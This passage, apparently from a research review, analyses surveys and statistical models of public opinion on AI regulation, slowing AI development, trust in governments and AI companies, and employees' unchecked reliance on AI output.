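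Quinnipiac's figures show no such effect on general opinion. The share of Americans who expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life was 55 percent in March and 53 percent in September. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the two-point fall could easily be due to chance. The share had changed much more in the year before the March poll, rising from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent.

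This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question was about daily life. Someone alarmed by an AI agent breaking into a government portal may still find a chatbot helpful for email. Quinnipiac reported no figure in March for trust in company leaders, so these polls can't show whether the incidents reduced that trust. OpenAI also disclosed some of the incidents only after the September poll.

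The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a similar pattern over a shorter period when it interviewed the same 1,241 people in February or March and again in June or July. The share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 percent, and the share expecting AI to affect the country badly went from 42 to 39 percent. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The survey could have missed a shift of a few points, but it did detect a large one on another question, as opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent. Nearby construction may change people's minds more than reports of software misbehaving elsewhere.

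There may also be fewer people left to persuade. In Poortinga and Pidgeon's survey on genetically modified food, bad news carried the most weight with undecided people. The share of Americans with no opinion on whether AI would do more harm or good in their lives fell from 18 percent in April 2025 to 13 percent in September 2026.

### How wording changes the answer on pace

Almost the same share of respondents said "too fast" in the Pew and AP-NORC polls, 63 and 64 percent, but the questions differed. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16 percent chose it. Another 19 percent said the pace was about right, and 2 percent said it was too slow. In the AP-NORC poll, 27 percent said about right and 8 percent said too slow, so almost everyone gave an opinion.

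Among Pew respondents who gave an opinion, 75 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly (63 ÷ 84), compared with about 65 percent in the AP-NORC poll. The most likely explanation for the gap is that many unsure people say "about right" when a pollster doesn't offer "unsure" as an answer. But the polls were seven months apart, and AP-NORC asked specifically about AI in the United States, so some of the difference could be real.

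Questions that seem similar can measure different things. In March, 51 percent of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had *expected*. That group includes people who were delighted by the surprise and excludes anyone who had always expected AI to develop dangerously fast.

Wording affects answers most when pollsters ask what should be done. In September, Quinnipiac gave people four statements about what AI companies should do and asked which came closest to their view. Thirty percent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that month that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Yet in the Future of Life Institute's survey a year earlier, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove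 that AI was safe, a stricter condition than Quinnipiac's.

These surveys asked different questions, so their results could differ even if nobody changed their mind. The Future of Life Institute asked whether people supported a pause, while Quinnipiac made them choose between stopping and slowing. Someone who prefers slowing down can also support a pause. If all of the 30 percent who chose stopping and about three-quarters of the 47 percent who chose slowing would support a pause, total support would be 65 percent. A campaigner can therefore cite an honest poll to report that two-thirds of Americans want a pause, and an opponent can cite another to report that only three in ten want to stop.

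Neither figure measures how many people would reject AI no matter how well it was overseen. The Wisconsin survey comes closest. 27 percent of respondents agreed that creating AI is wrong "regardless of the potential benefits", though half of those agreed only somewhat, and 50 percent disagreed. As with the similar question about modified food, the 27 percent is best treated as an upper limit, because Eom and colleagues mentioned benefits but not safeguards.

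## Survey models of who wants AI regulated or slowed

Researchers fit statistical models to each respondent's survey answers to find out whether the Americans who distrust AI companies are also the ones who want AI to slow down. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed of these models, based on an online survey of 1,098 American adults from the summer of 2023.

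### What Bullock and colleagues measured

The researchers scored support for slowing AI by averaging people's answers to three statements on a seven-point scale. Two statements favoured public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI. The third opposed such regulation, so they reversed its score. The average was 4.79, with a standard deviation of 1.56. They also measured support for bans on developing AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on developing sentient AI. Average support for these bans was almost as high, at 4.71.

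The measure of perceived risk was how strongly people agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction and that it might harm them personally, other Americans and future generations. The measure of trust in AI systems was whether they trusted chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. The score for trust in companies combined a general question with two specific ones, on whether the creators of language models put safety over profits and whether AI's creators can control all its current and future versions.

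Only one of the three questions used to score trust in government was about trust. The other two asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so someone who thinks the government is powerful but dishonest could get a middling score.

### Three nested models

Bullock and colleagues fitted three nested models, each adding predictors to the one before. The first used only how often people encountered AI and personal characteristics such as age, sex, income and political orientation. It explained 8 percent of the variance in support for slowing AI and 6 percent in support for bans. The second added the three kinds of trust, and the third added perceived risk. The table shows the standardised coefficients for the second and third models.

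| | Slowing, trust only | Slowing, trust and risk | Bans, trust only | Bans, trust and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |
| Variance explained (%) | 28 | 46 | 20 | 46 |

Trust and perceived risk seem to matter about equally for support for slowing AI, adding 20 and 18 percentage points to the variance explained, but this depends on the order in which the researchers entered them. Perceived risk has a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI, so it would explain 36 percent of the variance by itself. If the researchers had entered it first, trust and personal characteristics together could have added only 10 points. For bans, they could have added only 5. People who distrust AI and its makers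 also tend to see more danger in it, so trust and perceived risk explain some of the same variance, which is counted under whichever is entered first.

The coefficient for trust in companies shows the same overlap when the outcome is support for bans. It is −0.11 before perceived risk is added to the model and indistinguishable from zero afterwards. People who trust the companies are less supportive of bans, but apparently only because they also see less danger. As in the older studies of trust, the model can't show whether trust or the perception of less danger comes first.

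### Predicting three people's answers

The full model can predict how strongly a particular person will support slowing AI. Suppose Walter is one standard deviation above average on perceived risk and one below average on all three kinds of trust. Marta's scores are the reverse of his. Dipa shares Walter's worries and his distrust of companies and AI systems, but she trusts the government. All three are average in everything else. Each row of the table shows how much one predictor contributes to predicted support, in standard deviations.

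| | Walter | Marta | Dipa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | −0.49 | +0.49 |
| Trust in government | −0.16 | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | +0.14 | −0.14 | +0.14 |
| Trust in AI systems | +0.18 | −0.18 | +0.18 |
| Total | +0.65 | −0.65 | +0.97 |
| Predicted support (1 to 7) | 5.80 | 3.78 | 6.30 |

Walter's score is his total multiplied by the standard deviation, plus the average: 0.65 × 1.56 + 4.79 ≈ 5.80. That is about two points above Marta's, and three-quarters of the gap comes from perceived risk. Even Marta's score is close to the neutral 4, so the model doesn't predict that a calm, trusting person will firmly oppose slowing AI.

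These predictions are rough because the model leaves 54 percent of the variance unexplained. Its typical error is 1.56 × √0.54, or about 1.15 points. About two-thirds of people with Walter's scores should fall between 4.7 and 6.9, and about two-thirds of people with Marta's should fall between 2.6 and 4.9.

Dipa comes out half a point above Walter on support for slowing AI, perhaps because he doubts that the government could slow anything down. Yet he would happily get rid of AI altogether, while she would use it once someone had tested it. Support for slowing AI is therefore a poor way to distinguish people who want oversight from people who reject AI.

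### How trust in government changes sign

Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust the government more are more in favour of regulation, but this is true only when the other predictors are held fixed. In the raw data, people who trust governments more tend to be less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28, using the single question about trust in governments).

The sign changes because people who trust one institution usually trust the others. Answers to the single question correlate 0.68 with trust in companies and 0.62 with trust in AI systems, and both kinds of trust go with less support for slowing AI. The three-question score for trust in government correlates −0.05 with support for slowing AI. Trust in companies correlates −0.41 with that support and 0.50 with the government score. When trust in companies is held fixed, the coefficient for government becomes (−0.05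 + 0.41 × 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50²), or about 0.21.

Both results are correct because they come from different comparisons. A campaigner looking for supporters of a slowdown should not start with people who trust the government. But among people who trust AI and its makers equally, those with more faith in the government will probably be slightly keener on a slowdown.

Some of that faith in government is a belief that regulation can work. When Bullock and colleagues measured faith in government using only the question about trust, without the two about power, its coefficient in the full model fell from 0.16 to 0.08. It makes sense that people who think governments can't control AI developers are less interested in regulation.

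### Safety and innovation in seven countries

In the conjoint experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg ran in December 2025, the 12-point preference for safety over innovation was similar for proposals on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, but varied greatly between countries.

Before the experiment, participants also rated their agreement that AI "requires regulation" from 1 to 7. The table shows the average rating, then how many percentage points more often people chose a proposal with the first feature than one with the second. A negative number means they preferred the second.

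| | AI requires regulation | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 5.40 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14 | −3 | 7 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 4.77 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| China | 5.59 | 1 | 10 | −4 |

When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, British respondents must have chosen safety about 70 percent of the time and Americans about 65 percent. In India and China, the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from zero.

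Agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China, where the preference for safety was weakest. This may be partly because Chinese participants gave higher ratings to everything, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to differences in how people use rating scales. But people can also want the government to regulate AI to help the industry grow, so agreeing that AI needs regulation doesn't necessarily mean believing that it is dangerous or should slow down.

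Americans cared much more about what a regulation was for than about who wrote it. A safety aim raised support for a proposal by 17 points, while government authorship raised it by only 3.

People had a stronger preference for safety if they saw AI as risky, found its consequences unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly. Left-right ideology made little difference.

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey gives no support to the idea that people want AI regulated because they don't understand it. The survey tested knowledge of AI with three factual questions, including which of several companies worked on AI, and about 23 percent of people got all three right. With other characteristics held fixed, those people agreed more strongly than others that AI requires regulation, by 0.26 points. They also had a stronger preference for government over industry rules, and they preferred safety to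 innovation about as much as everyone else did. The quiz may partly measure attention, since people who click through a survey without reading it will usually get at least one question wrong, and 39 percent of participants failed a separate attention check.

The study also compared an "elite" of 1,632 people, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger. Lundgren and Tallberg treat this as a difference between social classes, but some of it may be a difference between countries. High earners made up 48 percent of the Indian sample and 35 percent of the Chinese one, but only about 13 percent of the American, British and German ones. The elite group therefore probably contains many people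 from India and China, the two countries with the weakest preference for safety, one of which also had the strongest preference for government. Comparing the elite with the other group within each country would show how much of the difference is due to class.

### Why the studies disagree about trust

Bullock and colleagues found that people who trust AI companies are less keen to slow AI down. Lundgren and Tallberg report that neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government is significantly associated with support for regulation.

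In Lundgren and Tallberg's main model, people with high trust in technology firms scored 0.133 points higher on agreement that AI requires regulation than people with low trust. The standard error (the typical error due to sampling) was 0.080. An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, so this one is not significant, and the text is right about this model. The table marks the estimate with an asterisk, which means significant according to the printed key, but the asterisks fit looser thresholds than the key gives. A second model, which only separated people who agreed from people who didn't, gave a significant estimate of 0.262 with a standard error of 0.116, meaning the odds of agreeing were about 30 percent higher among people who trusted the firms. If trust in firms has any effect here, it is the opposite of the one Bullock and colleagues found.

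The results most likely disagree because the surveys asked different questions. A person can trust AI companies completely and still agree that AI requires regulation, since the companies often say so themselves and the regulation might suit them. It is harder to trust them completely and also want the government to slow them down. Most people in each of the seven countries agreed that AI requires regulation, so respondents differed less on that question and there was less for trust to explain.

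Perceived risk also correlated more strongly with support for slowing AI in the American survey (0.60) than with agreement that AI requires regulation in the seven-country survey (0.11). The second figure somewhat understates the relationship, partly because it comes from single questions, which are less reliable than averages of several. In addition, people who called AI neither a risk nor an opportunity agreed least that it requires regulation, and a correlation can't capture a dip in the middle. With other characteristics held fixed, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the regulation question than people who saw it as an opportunity, a real but modest difference on a seven-point scale.

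The studies also differed in ways unrelated to the strength of the question. One surveyed Americans in 2023, and the other surveyed people in seven countries in 2025. Bullock and colleagues controlled for trust in AI systems, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg did not measure it. These two studies can't show how much each difference contributed, because neither asked the same people both questions.

The two studies' results on trust in government are more similar than they look, because in both, trust barely predicts who wants AI regulated. Bullock and colleagues' coefficient was only 0.08 when they used the plain question about trust. In the other study, people with high trust in government scored 0.12 points higher than people with low trust, a difference that is also about 0.08 standard deviations and is not significant.

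### Whether to have rules and how strict to make them

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. Interviewers asked them both whether there should be legal requirements for AI and whether the rules the European Union was then planning were too strict, appropriate or not strict enough.

The researchers used a Bayesian network, a diagram of arrows between survey answers. Each answer has a table of its probabilities for every combination of the answers that point to it. A computer searched for the arrows that best fitted the data without making the diagram too complicated, then repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data to see which arrows kept appearing. The researchers ruled out some arrows in advance, such as those from an opinion about AI to someone's age or vote.

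Ninety percent of respondents wanted legal requirements. Support was 93 percent among people who thought the EU's rules weren't strict enough, and still 73 percent among people who thought they were too strict. It was 94 percent among left-wing voters and 88 percent among right-wing voters.

Cremaschi and colleagues report that people's view of the EU rules explained 32.9 percent of the variance in support for legal requirements, and their voting intention 13.4 percent. These figures are probably shares of the variation in the network's predictions, because they can't be shares of the variance in people's answers. When 90 percent of people say yes, the variance in answers is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The averages of the groups with different views of the EU rules have a variance of only about 0.004, less than 5 percent of that. The figures still show which predictors matter most, but the network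 is much worse at predicting individuals than they suggest.

People who feared AI more tended to want stricter rules, but their fear was hardly related to whether they wanted rules at all. Among people who strongly agreed that AI might become uncontrollable, 48 percent said the EU's rules weren't strict enough, compared with 17 percent of those who strongly disagreed. But this fear accounted for 0.4 percent of the variation in the network's predictions about legal requirements. This fits the explanation for why the other two studies disagree, which is that nearly everyone accepts that there should be rules, so answers vary with perceived risk mainly when the question is how far the rules should go.

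Only 23 percent of the Germans had heard of the EU's rules, so many were probably reacting to a short description and may have answered based on their general feelings about AI. The survey also didn't measure trust, so it can't show whether trust works the same way as fear.

### Wanting rules from a distrusted government

Most Americans told Pew Research Center that they had little confidence in the government to regulate AI, yet most told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate it. It seems odd to want more regulation from a government one expects to regulate badly.

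Economists have found the same pattern in other areas. *Regulation and Distrust*, by Aghion, Algan and colleagues, tries to explain why people in countries with bad governments want more government intervention. It proposes that they consider business even worse than government. In the paper's mathematical model, some business owners harm other people, for example by polluting, and some officials take bribes. Voters must choose between leaving businesses alone and letting these officials decide who may open one. If enough business owners are harmful, voters are better off letting the officials decide, because the officials still stop some of the harm.

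Suppose Dipa expects AI companies to release ten dangerous models if nobody stops them, and thinks government inspectors would catch only three. She would truthfully tell a pollster that she has little confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. She would still want the inspectors, unless she thought their delays to safe models would do more damage than the three dangerous models would have done.

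Aghion and colleagues tested their idea with international surveys from the 1980s to the early 2000s. People with no confidence in major companies scored 0.20 points higher on a ten-point scale of support for the government taking more responsibility for providing for people. Having no confidence in civil servants made no detectable difference (0.03 points). In a separate survey of formerly communist countries, people who distrusted the government were 3 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy to a market one. These effects are small, and the questions were about welfare and economic systems, not dangerous technologies. But they show that people who distrust the government don't necessarily want less of it, and that distrust of business can make people want more.

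More recent evidence on AI fits this comparison. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,690 adults, taken during a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model. Asked who should have the final say in disputes over AI safety, 49 percent chose the government and 15 percent chose AI companies. But only 30 percent trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe, and 14 percent trusted Anthropic more, so most people evidently picked neither.

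Even so, 81 percent told Verasight that the government should be able to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. At least 51 percent (81 − 30) must therefore want the government to have this power even though they don't trust its judgement more than Anthropic's. The question didn't specify who would decide whether a system posed a risk. Since 89 percent also wanted independent reviews of the most powerful models, many people may want outside experts to test the models and the government to enforce the results.

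The American survey from 2023 supports this. Respondents' trust in governments averaged only 3.09 out of 7, but their agreement that governments have the power to enforce AI regulations effectively averaged 4.79. People may want the government involved because it can force a company to stop, which an independent laboratory can't do however much people trust it.

This explanation works only if Dipa thinks the government is incompetent or a little corrupt. If she thought it was working for the AI companies and would protect them from smaller competitors or lawsuits, regulation could leave her worse off than no regulation. Verasight found that 43 percent of Americans thought the companies' own proposals for regulation were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9 percent thought they were genuine attempts to protect the public. People who hold the first view have a reason to care who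 drafts a law as well as whether it passes.

### Problems with asking everything at once

All of these models use surveys that questioned each person only once, so a habit of agreeing with almost any statement can create correlations between answers. If this habit accounts for 20 percent of the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated sets of answers, their correlation will be 0.20.

Bullock and colleagues had people rate one statement supporting regulation to slow AI and another opposing it, which allows a rough check on whether people tend to agree with any statement. Someone who answered consistently would give two ratings that add up to 8. The averages, 4.90 and 3.40, add up to 8.30, so people agreed slightly too readily, by about 0.15 points per statement. That is small, but a minority could still have agreed with everything. All the statements about bans and perceived risk were worded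 so that agreement meant more concern, while the measure of support for slowing AI included the reversed statement. This difference could be part of the reason perceived risk predicted support for bans (0.59) better than support for slowing AI (0.49).

Bullock and colleagues ran a different check, measuring how much of the variance in all the main answers a single factor could explain. It explained 37 percent, below the customary warning level of 50 percent, though they acknowledge that this doesn't rule the problem out. They also note that asking so many questions about AI's dangers may have pushed people towards particular answers.

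A bigger problem is that perceived risk may partly result from wanting AI stopped. An illustrator who has lost work to image generators may want a ban for that reason, then agree that AI will harm future generations because it supports her case. In the model, her perceived risk would appear as the cause of her support for a ban. A general dislike of technology could also lead her to give both answers. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that techno-scepticism and other values predicted support for governing AI, but none of the models here includes them. The coefficient of 0.49 is therefore useful for predicting who supports slowing AI, but not how much support would change if a company or scientist made people more or less afraid.

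The coefficient for trust in government may also be out of date. Joe Biden was president when the survey ran in the summer of 2023, and Pew found that Democrats lost confidence in the government on AI between 2024 and 2026 while Republicans gained some. Bullock and colleagues controlled for whether respondents were liberal or conservative, which removes some of the influence of party, but a new survey could still find a different coefficient.

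## Surveys of people who rely on AI without checking it

Models of survey answers show who wants AI regulated, but not whether anyone accepts what AI companies say without checking it. One way to look for such complacent deference is to ask people how they use AI. In the largest study to do this, 66 percent of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Much of the apparent complacency in that figure comes from how the question was asked.

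### Employees who skip the checks

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 adults online in 47 countries, just over 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran the study, and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI, paid for part of it. The 32,352 participants with jobs also answered questions about AI at work.

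The 66 percent includes 24 percent who said they had relied on unevaluated output only "rarely", so 42 percent did so sometimes or more often. These percentages cover only employees who use AI. About a quarter of employees never use it at work, and a third of the sample had no job, so the 66 percent is about 32 percent of everyone surveyed, and the 42 percent is about 21 percent.

Many of the same people check AI's output at other times. In the survey, employees reported how often they took steps such as verifying the output's accuracy or considering the tool's limitations. On average, 48 percent took these steps most of the time or always, and 5 percent never did. Skipping a check can be sensible when someone has asked for a synonym but reckless when she has asked for a drug dose, and the survey didn't record what the output was for. Some of it needed checking, since 56 percent said AI had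 led them to make mistakes in their work.

Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report complacent or inappropriate use (63 versus 46 percent), even after the researchers accounted for how often employees used AI. They were also more likely to say they engaged critically with it most of the time (53 versus 40 percent). These answers make more sense if trained people use AI for more kinds of work, and check some of it carefully and some of it not at all, than if the answers reflect two opposite attitudes.

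People may also skip checks they think are necessary. For example, an accountant ten minutes from a deadline may send figures they distrust. Employees who felt more strain at work reported more complacent use of AI (a correlation of 0.31), and 48 percent of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use it.

The best evidence that trust itself makes people careless comes from a model of critical engagement among employees whose organisations use AI. Trust in AI at work had a standardised coefficient of −0.24, so more trusting employees scrutinised AI less than others with the same AI literacy and experience of its benefits and problems. But trusting employees also tend to have more AI literacy and to see more benefits, and both go with more scrutiny. The correlations Gillespie and colleagues report imply that the overall correlation between trust and scrutiny should be between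 −0.03 and 0.06 if the two weakest predictors are ignored, so asking employees whether they trust AI would barely help a manager find the careless ones.

### Whether the same people want regulation

Seventy percent of the whole sample said AI regulation was needed, 17 percent said it wasn't, and 13 percent were unsure. Agreement ranged from 48 percent in India to 86 percent in Finland. People who skip checks and see no need for regulation would be better candidates for complacent deference, but the study doesn't report how many people fit both descriptions.

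The published figures don't show how many employees who use AI both skip checks at least sometimes and don't say regulation is needed. If 30 percent of these employees don't say regulation is needed, as in the whole sample, the share who do both could be anywhere from 0 to 30 percent. It would be about 13 percent (0.42 × 0.30) if the two were unrelated.

The true share may be higher, because the groups that report the most complacent use are also less likely to want regulation. Of people with high incomes, 54 percent said regulation was needed, compared with 72 to 75 percent of everyone else. Of people under 35, 61 percent said so, compared with 79 percent of those over 55. But these are group averages, and the high earners who want regulation could be the same ones who skip checks.

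High earners may also think that someone is already checking. Among them, 69 percent considered current rules and safeguards adequate, compared with 28 percent of people with low incomes. People may see no need for more regulation because they think government inspectors are a waste of money, or because they value inspectors and believe they are already at work. That second belief is often poorly informed, since 83 percent of the sample couldn't name or recall any law or policy in their country that applied to AI.

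### Why trust is higher in emerging economies

In the study, answers differed most between people in 17 emerging economies, including China, India, Nigeria and Brazil, and people in the richer countries that the International Monetary Fund calls advanced economies. The table shows the percentage of people in each group who gave each answer.

| | Emerging | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI systems | 57 | 39 |
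| Expect benefits from AI | 90 | 79 |
| Concerned about its risks | 78 | 79 |
| Consider current safeguards adequate | 55 | 37 |
| Have at least moderate confidence in big technology companies | 84 | 64 |
| Have at least moderate confidence in their government's use of AI | 65 | 58 |

Gillespie and colleagues think people in emerging economies trust AI more mainly because they have more to gain from it. A chatbot that answers medical questions is more useful to someone who lives far from a doctor, and one that writes good English can help a small firm sell abroad. People in emerging economies are as concerned about the risks as people elsewhere, which fits this explanation because it suggests that they see the dangers but expect greater benefits.

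In their own statistical model, belief in current safeguards, combined with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI, predicted trust more strongly than expected benefits did, with coefficients of 0.62 and 0.23. However, one of the statements used to measure belief in safeguards was that there are enough of them "to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI. Agreeing with that is close to saying that one trusts AI, so the 0.62 probably overstates how much these institutional factors matter.

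Some of the contrast may come from who answered the surveys. Online panels in poorer countries tend to attract educated, urban and well-off people, and 87 percent of the Indian sample had a university degree, compared with 31 percent of the German one. The gap between the two groups of countries remained when the researchers controlled for age and education. But that adjustment can't show what Indians without degrees think, because the sample included only about 130 of them.

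### Less trust in more democratic countries

Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, suggest that people used to unexplained official decisions may stop demanding explanations, and that people who defer to political authority may accept a machine's unexplained output in the same way. If so, high trust in AI in authoritarian countries would be something like complacent deference across a whole population.

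Researchers compared the Melbourne study's 47 country averages with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. Without controls, each extra point on the index was associated with 0.18 points less trust in AI on a seven-point scale. They then controlled for GDP per person and for the sample's age, sex, education, and self-reported AI knowledge, skill and training. The coefficient for trust shrank to −0.044 (standard error 0.032) and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The coefficients for accepting AI (−0.046) and for considering it trustworthy (−0.068) also shrank but remained statistically significant.

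These differences are small. A country five points higher on the index would, on average, score about a third of a point lower on trustworthiness. Norway and Finland are both among the most democratic countries, yet their average trust in AI differs by 1.2 points. The full model also has 11 predictors for only 47 countries, so a few unusual countries could change its results. But the negative relationship persisted when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, when they used two other measures of democracy, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. Accounting for democracy in a simple comparison of emerging and advanced economies reduced the gap between them by 35 to 40 percent.

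Expected economic gain is one rival explanation. Controlling for GDP accounts for differences in national wealth, but not in how much people hope to gain from AI. The Melbourne averages suggest that such hopes do not fully explain trust. Expected benefits averaged 3.9 out of 5 in each of seven countries: Egypt, Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico. Yet trust averaged 4.9 out of 7 in Egypt and between 4.0 and 4.4 in the other six. Egyptians also rated current safeguards more highly, at 5.1 compared with 3.9 to 4.4.

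Egyptians may really believe in those safeguards, or they may be reluctant to criticise their country's rules in a survey. Kiss and Rosa-García did not test for such reluctance. If it explained the gap between emerging and advanced economies, the gap should be widest on questions about the government. But the gap is 7 points for confidence in the government's use of AI, compared with 20 points for confidence in big technology companies. This is weak evidence against such reluctance among Egyptians, because the emerging economies include democracies where people criticise the government freely.

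A list experiment would be a better test. Researchers would show half the participants four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus "I trust the government to keep AI safe", then ask only how many statements each person agreed with. The difference between the two averages would estimate the share of people who agree with the fifth statement, without anyone revealing their own answer. If far more people agreed when asked directly, fear of criticising the government would be a likely reason.

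A third possibility is that people in some countries habitually choose higher numbers, as Chinese participants apparently did in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey. That habit alone can't explain why people in emerging economies expected more benefits but were no more concerned about risks, since it should have raised both answers. But it could still distort the comparison. If it added 5 points to each percentage in emerging economies, the real gap in expected benefits would be 6 points instead of 11, and people there would be about 6 points less concerned about risks. The controls for self-rated knowledge and skill probably remove some of this effect, because people who habitually choose high numbers will also choose them on those questions.

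### ChatGPT users and a more sceptical public

Using AI might also make people trust it. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024, using an online panel matched to the census on several characteristics. They asked people how often they used a tool such as ChatGPT and whether they thought science "enables us to overcome almost any problem" or replaces old problems with new ones. The table shows how each answer related to four attitudes, with the other predictors held fixed. The coefficients are in points on a seven-point scale, not standard deviations.

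| | Concern about AI | Support for developing AI | Benefits outweigh risks | AI's effects will be positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has used a tool such as ChatGPT | −0.26 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Optimism about science, per point | −0.17 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The questionnaire offered five answers about frequency of use, from never to daily, but the size of the standard errors suggests the analysis only compared users with non-users. If so, users scored 0.86 points higher than non-users on support for developing AI. Using ChatGPT may have increased their support, or people who already liked AI may have been quicker to try it. Age could also explain some of the difference, since younger people use these tools more and the published results include no coefficient for age.

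The question about science measures optimism about what science can achieve, though Palm and colleagues call it a measure of trust in science. A person could think science will cure most diseases and still want outsiders to check every laboratory.

The trend since then seems to contradict the idea that experience makes people more favourable towards AI. The share of Americans who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 70 percent in 2026, according to Gallup. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026, and the increase from 2025 to 2026 was the largest of any age group.

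People who use AI can rate it more favourably than non-users even if public opinion worsens as use spreads, because the first result compares people at a single time and the second compares the country at different times. Suppose that in one year 40 percent of people use AI and rate it 5 out of 7 on average, while non-users rate it 4. The overall average is 4.4. Two years later, 70 percent use it, but bad news has lowered both groups' ratings by 0.6, to 4.4 and 3.4. The overall average has fallen to 4.1, although users still rate AI one point higher than non-users do.

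In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work also rose, from 54 to 67 percent, while the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52 to 43 percent. The team suggests that people learned about AI's limitations by using it. This is plausible, but each survey questioned different people, so the results don't show whether the new users were the ones who became warier. Gallup's data don't show this either, and people who call themselves knowledgeable may have learned about AI from the news rather than from using it.

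### Relying on a tool and trusting its maker

Young Americans have also become more sceptical of the businesses that use AI. The share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use it responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent in a year, and the share with none rose from 29 to 41 percent. However, fewer Americans than in 2023 told Gallup that AI was worse than people at driving or at giving medical or financial advice.

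People elsewhere make a similar distinction. Across the 47 countries, 65 percent thought AI systems were accurate and helpful, but only 52 percent thought they were safe, secure and ethical. This helps explain how 66 percent of American employees could be using AI at work by late 2024 even though most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An employee can rely on a chatbot because it has summarised a hundred meetings well, but that record gives her no reason to believe its maker's promise that the next model won't help anyone build a weapon.

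Colin, who wants outsiders to repeat AI companies' safety tests, might well paste one of those summaries into an email without reading it. He would then be among the 66 percent who have relied on AI output without evaluating it, even though his attitude to the company is critical trust. The question measures whether people check a tool's output, not whether they trust its maker's safety claims.

None of these surveys measures complacent deference directly. The questions about trusting AI systems, which the democracy study also uses, are mostly about relying on output and sharing personal information. Palm and colleagues came closer when they asked whether Silicon Valley's innovators should have the freedom to innovate, and people who agreed were more supportive of developing AI (0.38 points for each point of agreement). But the statement also described the innovators as "planning intelligently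 for any collateral effects", so people who agreed may have been endorsing the planning as much as the freedom. Gallup's question about businesses covers the people in charge, but not whether anyone should check on them.

People in a country with high trust in AI can also strongly favor safeguards. Nigeria had the highest trust of the 47 countries, at 79 percent, yet 89 percent of Nigerians said that measures such as monitoring, human oversight and independent assurance would make them more willing to trust an AI system. In Japan, where only 28 percent trusted AI, 69 percent said the same, the lowest share of any country. Nigerians may be more likely to agree with survey statements in general, but their answers don't suggest that they would rather do without checks.

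In these data, complacent deference is probably easiest to find among the 17 percent of people worldwide who said AI regulation wasn't needed. But that group must also include some who distrust their government too much to want it involved, some who have judged for themselves that AI isn't dangerous, and some who think the existing rules are enough. A few complacent people will also have agreed that regulation is needed, because it sounds reasonable and saying so takes no effort.

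## Experiments with warnings about AI

Several research teams have given people a warning about AI and measured what changed. Surveys of how people use AI can't show whether they believe experts who call it dangerous, because the researchers don't give participants a warning. In the experiments, warnings usually made people a little more worried. It is less clear whether it mattered who gave the warning, since most of the experiments did not vary the speaker.

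### Headlines about extinction

Some critics say that warnings about human extinction distract people from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks, each with a few lines of text. Others read five about present harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would see different content in the same tone.

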